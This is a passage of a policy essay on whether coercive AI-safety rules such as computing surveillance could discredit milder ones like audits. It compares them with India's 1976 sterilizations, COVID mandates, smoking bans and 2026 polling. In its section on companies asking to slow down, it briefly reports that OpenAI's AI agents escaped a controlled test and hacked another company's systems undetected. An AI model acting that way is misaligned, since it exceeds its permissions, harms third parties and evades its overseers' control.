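PauseAI condemned the attack, wished Altman and his family safety, and said Moreno-Gama had never been one of its activists. He had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In December 2025 a moderator warned him after he wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI added that people with real fears and no peaceful outlet are more likely to act alone. That may be right, but Moreno-Gama did have a peaceful outlet and seems to have found it inadequate. Stop AI also condemned the violence, according to The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*.

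Solana had warned of something like this three years before. However, none of the passages the press has quoted from Moreno-Gama's writings mention the airstrikes in Yudkowsky's Time article, and nobody has shown that the article influenced him. The criminal complaint, as quoted by a reader of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, suggests another motive. Moreno-Gama wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to set an example to prove he was sincere. Solana, too, had treated violence as the test of whether people believed what they said about extinction.

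Yudkowsky rejects that test. He argues that attacking one executive, researcher or company could not prevent extinction, because the others would carry on and buy the same chips. In his view, only a worldwide ban would work, and that requires governments and public sympathy, which terrorism destroys.

The evidence on public sympathy is less clear than he suggests. Another reader cited a 2021 analysis by Orazani and colleagues, which combined laboratory experiments in which people read news reports about protests. Reports of nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by a modest 0.25 standard deviations. Reports of violence had no clear effect, changing support by −0.04 (margin of error −0.19 to +0.12). Other readers objected that researchers are reluctant to publish results that favour violence, and that such experiments do not capture how successful violent groups intimidate their critics.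 If the analysis is right, a single attack does not win the support that peaceful protest could have won, but it does not turn many people against the cause either. Repeated attacks, or a death, might have a much larger effect.

Business Today's *Sam Altman shares family photo after Molotov attack* reports that after the attack Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" and complained about a recent hostile article about him, but also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

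Some people in the industry blamed the violence on those who warn of extinction. A passage quoted in *It's going to get ugly on the AI front* (2026) attributes it instead to ordinary anger at layoffs, inequality and data centres that push up electricity bills. This explanation does not fit Moreno-Gama, whose writings were about extinction, but it is more convincing for the wider hostility to AI, including the arrests and reported threats that Scripps News mentions in local disputes over data centres.

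### When the companies asked to slow down

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and at first neither company knew. In September a researcher at Anthropic resigned publicly because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. A colleague who stayed, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

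On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate the speed of development, and governments to cooperate internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Three and a half years after White House reporters laughed at a call to halt AI development, the heads of two leading companies were asking for a slowdown, though this was far milder than what Yudkowsky had called for.

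Trump refused. According to Axios, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and he has argued that a slowdown would give China an advantage. On 29 September he and a group of technology executives agreed instead on voluntary measures, including independent evaluation of models and regular meetings on good practice. The accord created no binding federal rules, so companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

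### What the polls show

No poll seems to have asked the same question about testing or audits before and after each of these events, which would be the ideal evidence. The closest substitute is a Reuters/Ipsos poll that has asked Americans since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative effect on society. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 36 per cent said so in August and 39 per cent in September, the highest figure so far.

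With 1,277 people in the September poll, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the rise since August may be due to chance. But if the firebombing in April made people less worried about AI, their concern had recovered by September. The attack may still have harmed the cause, because news of the OpenAI hack could have raised concern by more than the attack lowered it. The question is also about AI in general, and someone can think that AI is harmful and still distrust the people who want to stop it.

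Most polls on slowing or regulating AI date from September and October 2026, so they show how much support there was after the year's main events, but not how support changed. The table compares the Reuters/Ipsos results with those of Quinnipiac University, reported in El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, and those of AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

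| Poll | Question | More caution | Less caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, 20 September | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good | 13% bad |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 20 September | Which matters more, safe development or staying ahead of the world? | 73% safety | 23% staying ahead |
| Quinnipiac, about 1 October | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% yes | not reported |
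| Quinnipiac, about 1 October | How fast should development go while its safety is assessed? | 30% pause, 47% slower | 14% same pace, 5% faster |
| AP-NORC, 8 October | Is AI developing too fast or too slowly? | 64% too fast | 27% about right, 8% too slow |

In the Quinnipiac poll, 77 per cent of people wanted a slowdown or pause, compared with 55 per cent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The wording probably explains most of the gap. Quinnipiac gave people a reason for the delay, while almost a third of Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or did not answer. Support for a slowdown is therefore broad, but part of it depends on the wording.

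Independent standards have more support than a halt to AI development. Only 30 per cent of respondents to the Quinnipiac poll wanted a pause, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Yet 73 per cent of the Quinnipiac respondents worried that future AI could threaten human survival. Many Americans evidently share some of Yudkowsky's fear but do not want the indefinite ban he demands, and his demand has not turned them against milder measures.

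The voluntary accord probably came too late to affect the Quinnipiac results, which were published about two days later. In the AP-NORC poll, published nine days after the accord, 67 per cent of people disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. The accord had not reassured most of the public, but there is no comparable earlier figure to show whether it reassured anyone.

Support may be dividing by party. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey, cited in Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million* (2026), found that about half of both Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast. The two polls used different questions, so comparing them doesn't prove that opinion changed. Still, a Republican president had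 rejected a slowdown, and Democrats had just spent months campaigning against the technology industry. Most people in both parties still want the government to keep AI under human control.

Distrust of AI companies could also become a problem for safety measures. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of respondents said they had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, and those companies are now among the most prominent advocates of a slowdown. So far the distrust seems to have strengthened the case for independent standards, but it could weaken that case if voters came to think that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted rules mainly to hold back competitors.

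All this support is also untested, because hardly anyone has yet lost a job, a service or a freedom to an AI safety measure. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 81 per cent put safety ahead of leading the race to innovate, while 69 per cent thought it important to keep competing with China. A strict limit on training would force some respondents to choose between the two.

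## Whether the comparison with AI safety holds

The worry that harsh measures against AI risk could discredit mild ones rests on an analogy with India, which runs in five steps:

1. A forecast of disaster convinces a government that it faces an emergency.
2. Officials use more force than the danger justifies.
3. Ordinary people get hurt.
4. Voters punish the party in power.
5. People also turn against harmless measures, because these remind them of the harsh ones.

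India went through the first four steps in 1976 and 1977, but the fifth happened only in part. Condom use caught up within about five years, but vasectomy never fully recovered. Vaccination probably fell for a time. The analogy with AI is weak for rules that apply to a few large companies and much stronger for rules that officials would have to enforce against the public.

### Yudkowsky and Ehrlich

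Few people have published this argument about AI, and nobody seems to have published all five steps. The closest version is Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), which appeared within days of Yudkowsky's article in Time. It compares him with Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Those famines never came, but the essay argues that India and China had adopted Ehrlich's ideas, and that this resulted in forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China. It finds "grim echoes" of this in Yudkowsky's wish to track all GPUs sold and to destroy rogue data centres. Human Progress republished the same text, so the two copies count as one source.

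The essay discusses the coercion but not how voters reacted or whether voluntary family planning suffered. It also rejects the milder open letter of 2023, which asked for a six-month pause, but on the separate ground that delaying AI would delay new drugs and so lead to deaths.

Other critics object to drastic remedies without mentioning India. Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, complains that Yudkowsky would risk a real nuclear war to prevent a theoretical extinction. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, rejects both the claim that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone and the long ban that is supposed to follow from it, but still wants society to reduce AI's risks much as it does those of other sciences. Solana took a similar position in 2023. Gyges and Solana opposed the extreme proposal without turning against ordinary precautions, but both follow AI far more closely than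 most voters do.

Scott Alexander's essay *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses the general problem without mentioning AI. Much of it is a dialogue about eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population through breeding, in which one character wants to keep even voluntary eugenics taboo. Francis Galton, who founded the movement, favoured voluntary methods, but his followers in the United States forcibly sterilized between 60,000 and 150,000 people.

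Alexander points out that environmentalism escaped this treatment. Ehrlich thought the United States should have helped India sterilize every man with three or more children, and called this "coercion in a good cause". He won two of the most valuable prizes in science in 1990 and became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 2012. University College London, by contrast, took Galton's name off a building in 2020. One of Alexander's characters concludes that eugenics fell into disgrace because its crimes got more public attention, even though India's campaign had many more victims.

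If that is right, discrediting is not automatic and depends partly on who is paying attention. But Ehrlich's prizes show only that his fellow scientists did not hold what happened in India against him. The people who turned away from vasectomy were Indian men, few of whom had probably heard of him. Advocates of AI safety might be discredited more easily, because they mostly live among the voters whom strict rules would affect.

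Ehrlich's reputation also varied with the audience. He died in March 2026, aged 93. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) referred to his failed forecasts in its title, and the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich’s Population Bomb* blamed him for India's sterilizations.

Alexander thinks that past atrocities should make people wary of similar actions, but should rarely make an opinion taboo, because a society that bans opinions cannot correct its mistakes. For AI, this would be a reason to distrust emergency powers while still letting people argue that AI could cause extinction.

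### An unproven forecast

Both forecasts start from a real trend, since India's population was growing fast and AI systems have improved quickly. The dispute is about where each trend leads. Ehrlich's forecast was wrong because food production grew faster than the population.

Pessimists Archive claimed that Yudkowsky was wrong too, because his favourite example, chess, has fixed rules and a computer can practise it millions of times. A reader replied that this explains why computers mastered chess first, but does not show that they cannot solve harder problems. The reader's argument is stronger. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 also showed that AI systems can do serious damage that their makers did not intend, though that is a long way from extinction.

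The essay's complaint about dates is harder to answer. It quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years the world has to go on before a prophet of doom admits a mistake. Ehrlich at least gave dates, so people could see that he was wrong. Yudkowsky once wrote that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Most of them will reach that age in 2027 or 2028, but their survival would not refute him, because he gave them a fair chance of it. People can gradually stop listening to a warning with no end date, even if it is never proved false.

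In India, however, voters objected to the force, and the backlash did not depend on the forecast being wrong. They elected the Janata Party even though it kept Congress's birth-rate goals almost unchanged. Advocates of AI safety therefore cannot assume that being right about the danger would protect them if a government hurt people in the name of AI safety.

Another of Alexander's characters defends Ehrlich on the grounds that he did what a citizen should: he believed that disaster was coming and took his case to governments, which have the authority to decide. The character argues that if Ehrlich had been right, mass sterilization might have saved the world, so he erred in judgement, not morality. Alexander rejects that conclusion but admits that he finds the problem hard. The defence fails in India's case, at least, because it relies on a legitimate government acting after due consideration.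 By 1976 India's government had jailed its opponents and censored the newspapers that might have told it what was happening.

### Advocates, governments and opponents

India's coercion came from its government. India started its programme in 1951, set yearly targets in the 1960s and began paying for each sterilization in 1966, two years before Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* came out, though the Washington Examiner traces the programme's roots to a chapter of the book. President Lyndon Johnson, whom Alexander counts among Ehrlich's supporters, made food aid depend on population control. That American pressure began before the book was published, and Johnson left office in January 1969, within a year of its publication.

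Ehrlich offered a justification that others were already using. According to The Conversation, he hoped rewards and penalties would be enough to keep family planning voluntary, but accepted that compulsory sterilization might be needed. Foreign money and pressure also contributed. Alexander reports that the World Bank made its help to India conditional on more sterilizations. But Sanjay Gandhi and the state governments set the quotas, and Indian police carried out the raids.

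Because of this difference, advocates deserve less of the blame, but their cause may still suffer. Nurses who had only offered contraceptives worked for the same health service as the officials who used force, and parents seem to have trusted those nurses less with vaccines afterwards. A government could likewise use AI risk as a pretext for controlling what people do with computers, regardless of what the people who warned of the risk wanted.

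The sterilization campaign also needed concentrated power. Ministers were already describing family planning as a war in the 1960s, but population forecasts did not lead to the campaign until the government had the powers of the Emergency. In the United States, AI safety laws have so far gone through elected legislatures after open debate in which the companies were well represented, and the president opposes a slowdown. Conditions would be closer to India's if a government took emergency powers after an AI disaster.

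AI safety is in one respect more exposed to a backlash than family planning was, because its opponents are already organized and funded. India's opposition had less than two months to prepare for the election, and many of its leaders had just left jail. The AI industry already has a campaign network, Leading the Future, with tens of millions of dollars to spend, and it would have good reason to publicize anyone hurt by a safety rule. Janata attacked compulsion but promised to continue family planning, whereas Leading the Future wants light national rules that would override stricter state ones. A backlash it led could therefore remove mild measures along with harsh ones.

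### COVID-19 mandates

India in 1976 is a distant comparison for countries with free elections and a free press. COVID-19 vaccination mandates are a closer one, because governments in those countries used compulsion against a danger and researchers measured how people responded.

The economists Schmelz and Bowles (2021), in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, surveyed the same 2,653 Germans in the spring and autumn of 2020. They asked how far each person would agree to be vaccinated if the government recommended vaccination but left it voluntary, and how far if the government required and checked it. Support for voluntary vaccination held steady at about two thirds. The share who fully agreed to compulsory vaccination fell from 44 to 28 per cent, although daily infections had risen fifteenfold.

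People who described themselves as more altruistic were more likely to accept voluntary vaccination, but no more likely to accept compulsory vaccination. Schmelz and Bowles suggest that compulsion can take away the feeling of doing a good deed. People may also see it as a sign that the state distrusts them, and distrust the state in return. Support for compulsion fell most among people who had lost trust in public institutions.

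A later study, *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2022), followed 2,018 people through three surveys up to May 2021. Only 3.3 per cent opposed voluntary vaccination in all three surveys, compared with 16.5 per cent for compulsory vaccination. Three quarters of the people who always opposed compulsory vaccination had been willing to be vaccinated voluntarily in at least one survey. Compulsion early in the pandemic might therefore have hardened opposition that was only temporary. By late July 2021, when 73 per cent of adults had had a dose, most willing people had already been vaccinated, and a mandate would have changed few minds in either direction.

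These people were reacting to a hypothetical mandate, since Germany had not imposed one at the time of the surveys. Karaivanov, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Vaccine Uptake*, measured what people did when governments required proof of vaccination to enter public venues and non-essential businesses. They used difference-in-differences to compare Canadian provinces that had announced a mandate with those that had not yet done so. Weekly first doses rose by more than 60 per cent after an announcement, and by the end of October 2021 the mandates had added up to 5 percentage points to a province's vaccination rate. They also estimated that mandates led to about 3.5 million extra first doses in Germany, though without a comparison group.

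Most other estimates also show an increase, though its size varies. The review *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission* cites gains of 13 points in France, 11 in Italy and 6 in Germany. In the United States, *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* links mandates for health workers to a rise of 3 to 6 points in the share vaccinated. However, according to *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors*, executive orders banning proof-of-vaccine mandates also increased vaccinations.

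The German surveys and the Canadian figures can both be right, because a person can get vaccinated to go to a restaurant and still resent it. The rise in doses is therefore little evidence about backlash. In India, sterilizations tripled in the year of the campaign, and the government lost the election at the end of it. Hiroshi Shigeoka, who worked on the Canadian study, was surprised by how much the announcement alone achieved, but the University of Tokyo (2022) noted that the research did not cover the ethics or politics of mandates.

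The comparison with AI depends on whether compulsion put people off other, voluntary measures. Rains and Richards reported that it did. In their data, American states with COVID-19 vaccine mandates later had lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines than states that had banned vaccination requirements.

Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, found a flaw in the analysis by Rains and Richards, which compared states with the same COVID-19 vaccination rate. If two states both reached 70 per cent but only one had a mandate, people in the other state were probably keener on vaccines and would have had more flu vaccinations whatever the mandate did. When Fitzgerald stopped adjusting for the COVID-19 vaccination rate, the states with mandates had higher uptake of boosters and of flu vaccines for both adults and children. Fitzgerald warns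 that neither analysis shows what mandates caused, because the two groups of states differ in many other ways.

Schmelz and Bowles have suggested that anger at mask and vaccination mandates spread to health workers, governments and science, but they did not measure this. The pandemic therefore gives good evidence that compulsion makes people less willing to do what is required, but little reliable evidence that it discredits voluntary measures.

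A mandate is also easier to reverse than a sterilization. Austria announced a general vaccination mandate and then withdrew it as the country became more divided over the issue, according to *Determinants of COVID-19 vaccine fatigue*.

### Smoking bans

Some compulsory rules have become more popular after people lived with them. France banned smoking in workplaces in February 2007 and in bars and restaurants in January 2008. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* (2013), Fong, Craig and colleagues interviewed about 1,700 smokers and 500 non-smokers by telephone just before the first ban. They interviewed as many as they could again in 2008 and 2012, and replaced those who had dropped out. The table shows the percentage who supported each ban.

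| | Before the bans | 2008 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers, ban in bars | 29 | 61 | 77 |
| Non-smokers, ban in bars | 62 | 82 | 88 |
| Smokers, ban in restaurants | 53 | 77 | 88 |
| Non-smokers, ban in restaurants | 80 | 90 | 94 |

Smokers also began to restrict smoking where the law did not apply, and the share with a smoke-free home rose from 23 to 37 per cent. The compulsory rule seems to have made a voluntary one more attractive, which is the opposite of discrediting it. But Fong and colleagues had no comparison country, and attitudes to smoking might have changed anyway, helped by the government's publicity campaigns.

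New Zealand had a similar experience over a much shorter time. *One year of smokefree bars and restaurants in New Zealand* reports that support for smoke-free pubs rose from 56 to 69 per cent between November 2004 and April 2005, as the country's smoke-free law took effect. Among smokers it rose from 22 to 42 per cent. A general change in attitudes could not explain so large a rise in five months.

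The evidence that support grows after a ban is weaker for outdoor areas and places such as hospital grounds. The review *Public support for smoke-free policies in outdoor areas and (semi-)private places* covers 12 studies that measured support before and after a ban. Support rose in six and did not change significantly in the other six, including two where it fell at first and then recovered. Only one of the 12 studies had a comparison site.

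Smoking bans had advantages that other compulsory rules may lack. Most non-smokers already supported them, everyone in a bar could notice the cleaner air, and smokers could step outside. A man the police took to a sterilization clinic in 1976 had no such alternative.

### Rules that reach into private life

A newer survey helps to show which rules people resent. For *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (2026), Schmelz and Bowles asked 3,306 Germans in April 2022 about five climate policies, and most of them about five COVID-19 policies too. Respondents said how willing they would be to follow each policy if it was voluntary and if the government enforced it.

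Enforcement made people less willing on average, and the drop in willingness was about 52 per cent greater for climate policies than for COVID-19 policies. If the limit was voluntary, 63 per cent were willing to keep their living room no warmer than 21°C, but only 25 per cent were willing if the government enforced it. Opposition to enforced measures ranged from a fifth of people for wearing masks to three fifths for eating less meat.

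People who believed that a policy worked usually minded its enforcement much less. Among the climate policies, the exceptions were the limits on meat and room temperature, which reached furthest into private life. For these, belief in the policy, concern about the climate and trust in public institutions all made little difference. Of the climate policies, limits on short-haul flights caused the least resentment, perhaps because Germans can take a train instead.

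Schmelz and Bowles do not conclude that governments should give up mandates, since smoking bans and seat-belt laws worked. Mother Jones (2026) reported that they advise governments to take more care the closer a rule comes to people's personal lives, and to offer attractive alternatives where possible. They surveyed Germans about heating and meat, so applying their results to AI is a guess. It is a reasonable one, because they found that dislike of control is partly a general trait that shows up across policies.

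### Two rules for AI

The table compares India's campaign with two possible AI rules. One is a law requiring outside audits of large developers, and the other is a system for monitoring everyone's computing.

| | India, 1976–77 | Audits of large developers | Surveillance of everyone's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom officials put under pressure | Mostly poor men, and government staff | A few companies | Anyone with a computer |
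| What the rule reaches | The body | Models and company records | Private files and homes |
| Penalty for refusing | Lost pay, housing or rations; arrest | A fine or a delayed release | Losing the computer; prosecution |
| Quotas for officials | Yes | Unlikely | Possible |
| Chance to object | Very little | Courts, lobbyists, press | Depends on courts and press |
| Can a later government undo it? | Rarely | Yes | The law, but not leaks of private data |

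A law could require any company that spends more than 100 million dollars training a model to pay an outside auditor every year, as California's SB 1047 would have done, and let a regulator delay a model that fails. If an audit cost 2 million dollars, it would add 2 per cent to the cost of the cheapest model covered. The public would hardly notice the rule, and a legislature could repeal it.

Two features of India's case would still be present: false reporting and official favouritism. Indian health workers invented patients to meet their targets, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a similar reason to report no problems. A government could also delay a model to punish a company that had annoyed it, but the company could sue and talk to journalists, which a labourer in Uttar Pradesh could not do in 1976.

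Audits could harm ordinary people by delaying useful products. Pessimists Archive's point about new drugs applies here, though much less to a delay of a few weeks than to a ban. Even if some patients died because of a delay, nobody could identify them, whereas every man sterilized by force knew what had happened to him. Voters are therefore unlikely to revolt against audits, especially since most Americans favour independent safety standards. If audits lost public support, the cause would more likely be a disaster involving a model that had passed one.

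In 2023 Yudkowsky called for governments to track every GPU sold, so they would know who owned the chips but not what people did with them. Surveillance of everyone's computing would go further than anything he proposed then, but pressure for it could grow if dangerous models became cheap to train. Limits on large data centres would no longer be enough, and a government determined to enforce a ban would have to monitor smaller computers. It might require a licence to own a powerful chip, make computers report what they are running, and let officials search homes.

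Such a system would accuse many innocent people even if it worked well. Suppose it monitors 100 million computers, of which 100 are training a forbidden model. It catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It would find 99 offenders and accuse about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one accusation in a thousand would be correct. Officials would have to search many homes, and the people they searched would tell their neighbours.

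Most of the features that made India's campaign so damaging could then appear. Ministers would want to show results, and the number of computers seized, being the easiest to count, could become a quota. A licence could turn into something like the sterilization certificate, which people needed for a house or a ration card. Prosperous people could hire lawyers to avoid enforcement, much as prosperous men escaped the raids of 1976. A government could also use the system to watch journalists and opponents. If it paid people to inform on their neighbours, as Chinese cities did under the one-child policy, it might damage trust between them.

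Better arguments about the danger of AI might not do much to prevent a backlash. In the German survey, people who believed in limits on heating and meat resented enforcement in their homes about as much as people who did not believe in the limits. Surveillance is much less cruel than forced surgery, and officials can return a confiscated computer. But almost every voter owns a computer, so far more people would have a personal reason to object.

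A 2023 German proposal to ban new fossil-fuel heating systems set off a bitter dispute about what people could have in their own homes. *Exposure to Climate Policy Costs and Public Backlash* (2026) notes that earlier research often found that voters punished governments for climate policies that affected them directly.

Coercive measures would endanger milder ones most if a single agency ran both. Companies and engineers who had watched officials search homes might stop reporting accidents to those officials, much as some Indian parents seem to have avoided vaccinators. Separate agencies would reduce that risk.

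A law to track chips could resemble either example, depending on its threshold. A law covering only orders of many thousands of chips would affect companies and governments, while a law covering all of them would also affect people who bought a chip to play games.

### The risk of doing too little

Supporters of strict rules can reply that weak rules also discredit safety. If a company published a safety plan, passed its tests and then caused a disaster, people might decide that testing was only for show. Newsom gave a similar argument as one of his reasons for vetoing SB 1047. The German survey gives the argument some support, because people accepted most enforced rules more readily when they believed the rules worked.

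Weak measures can also lead to harsh ones. India's early clinics and its loop campaign fell so far short of official goals that by 1976 ministers could present force as the only option left. A government that did little about AI until a disaster might likewise impose harsh measures under emergency powers, with few people willing to object. This is a good reason to adopt audits and accident reporting early, while legislatures have time to debate them and correct mistakes.

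It is a weaker argument for surveillance. A disaster would probably increase support for rules in the short run, so a government would not need to build the harshest system in advance. Anyone can also call a milder measure inadequate, as Indian ministers did in 1976.
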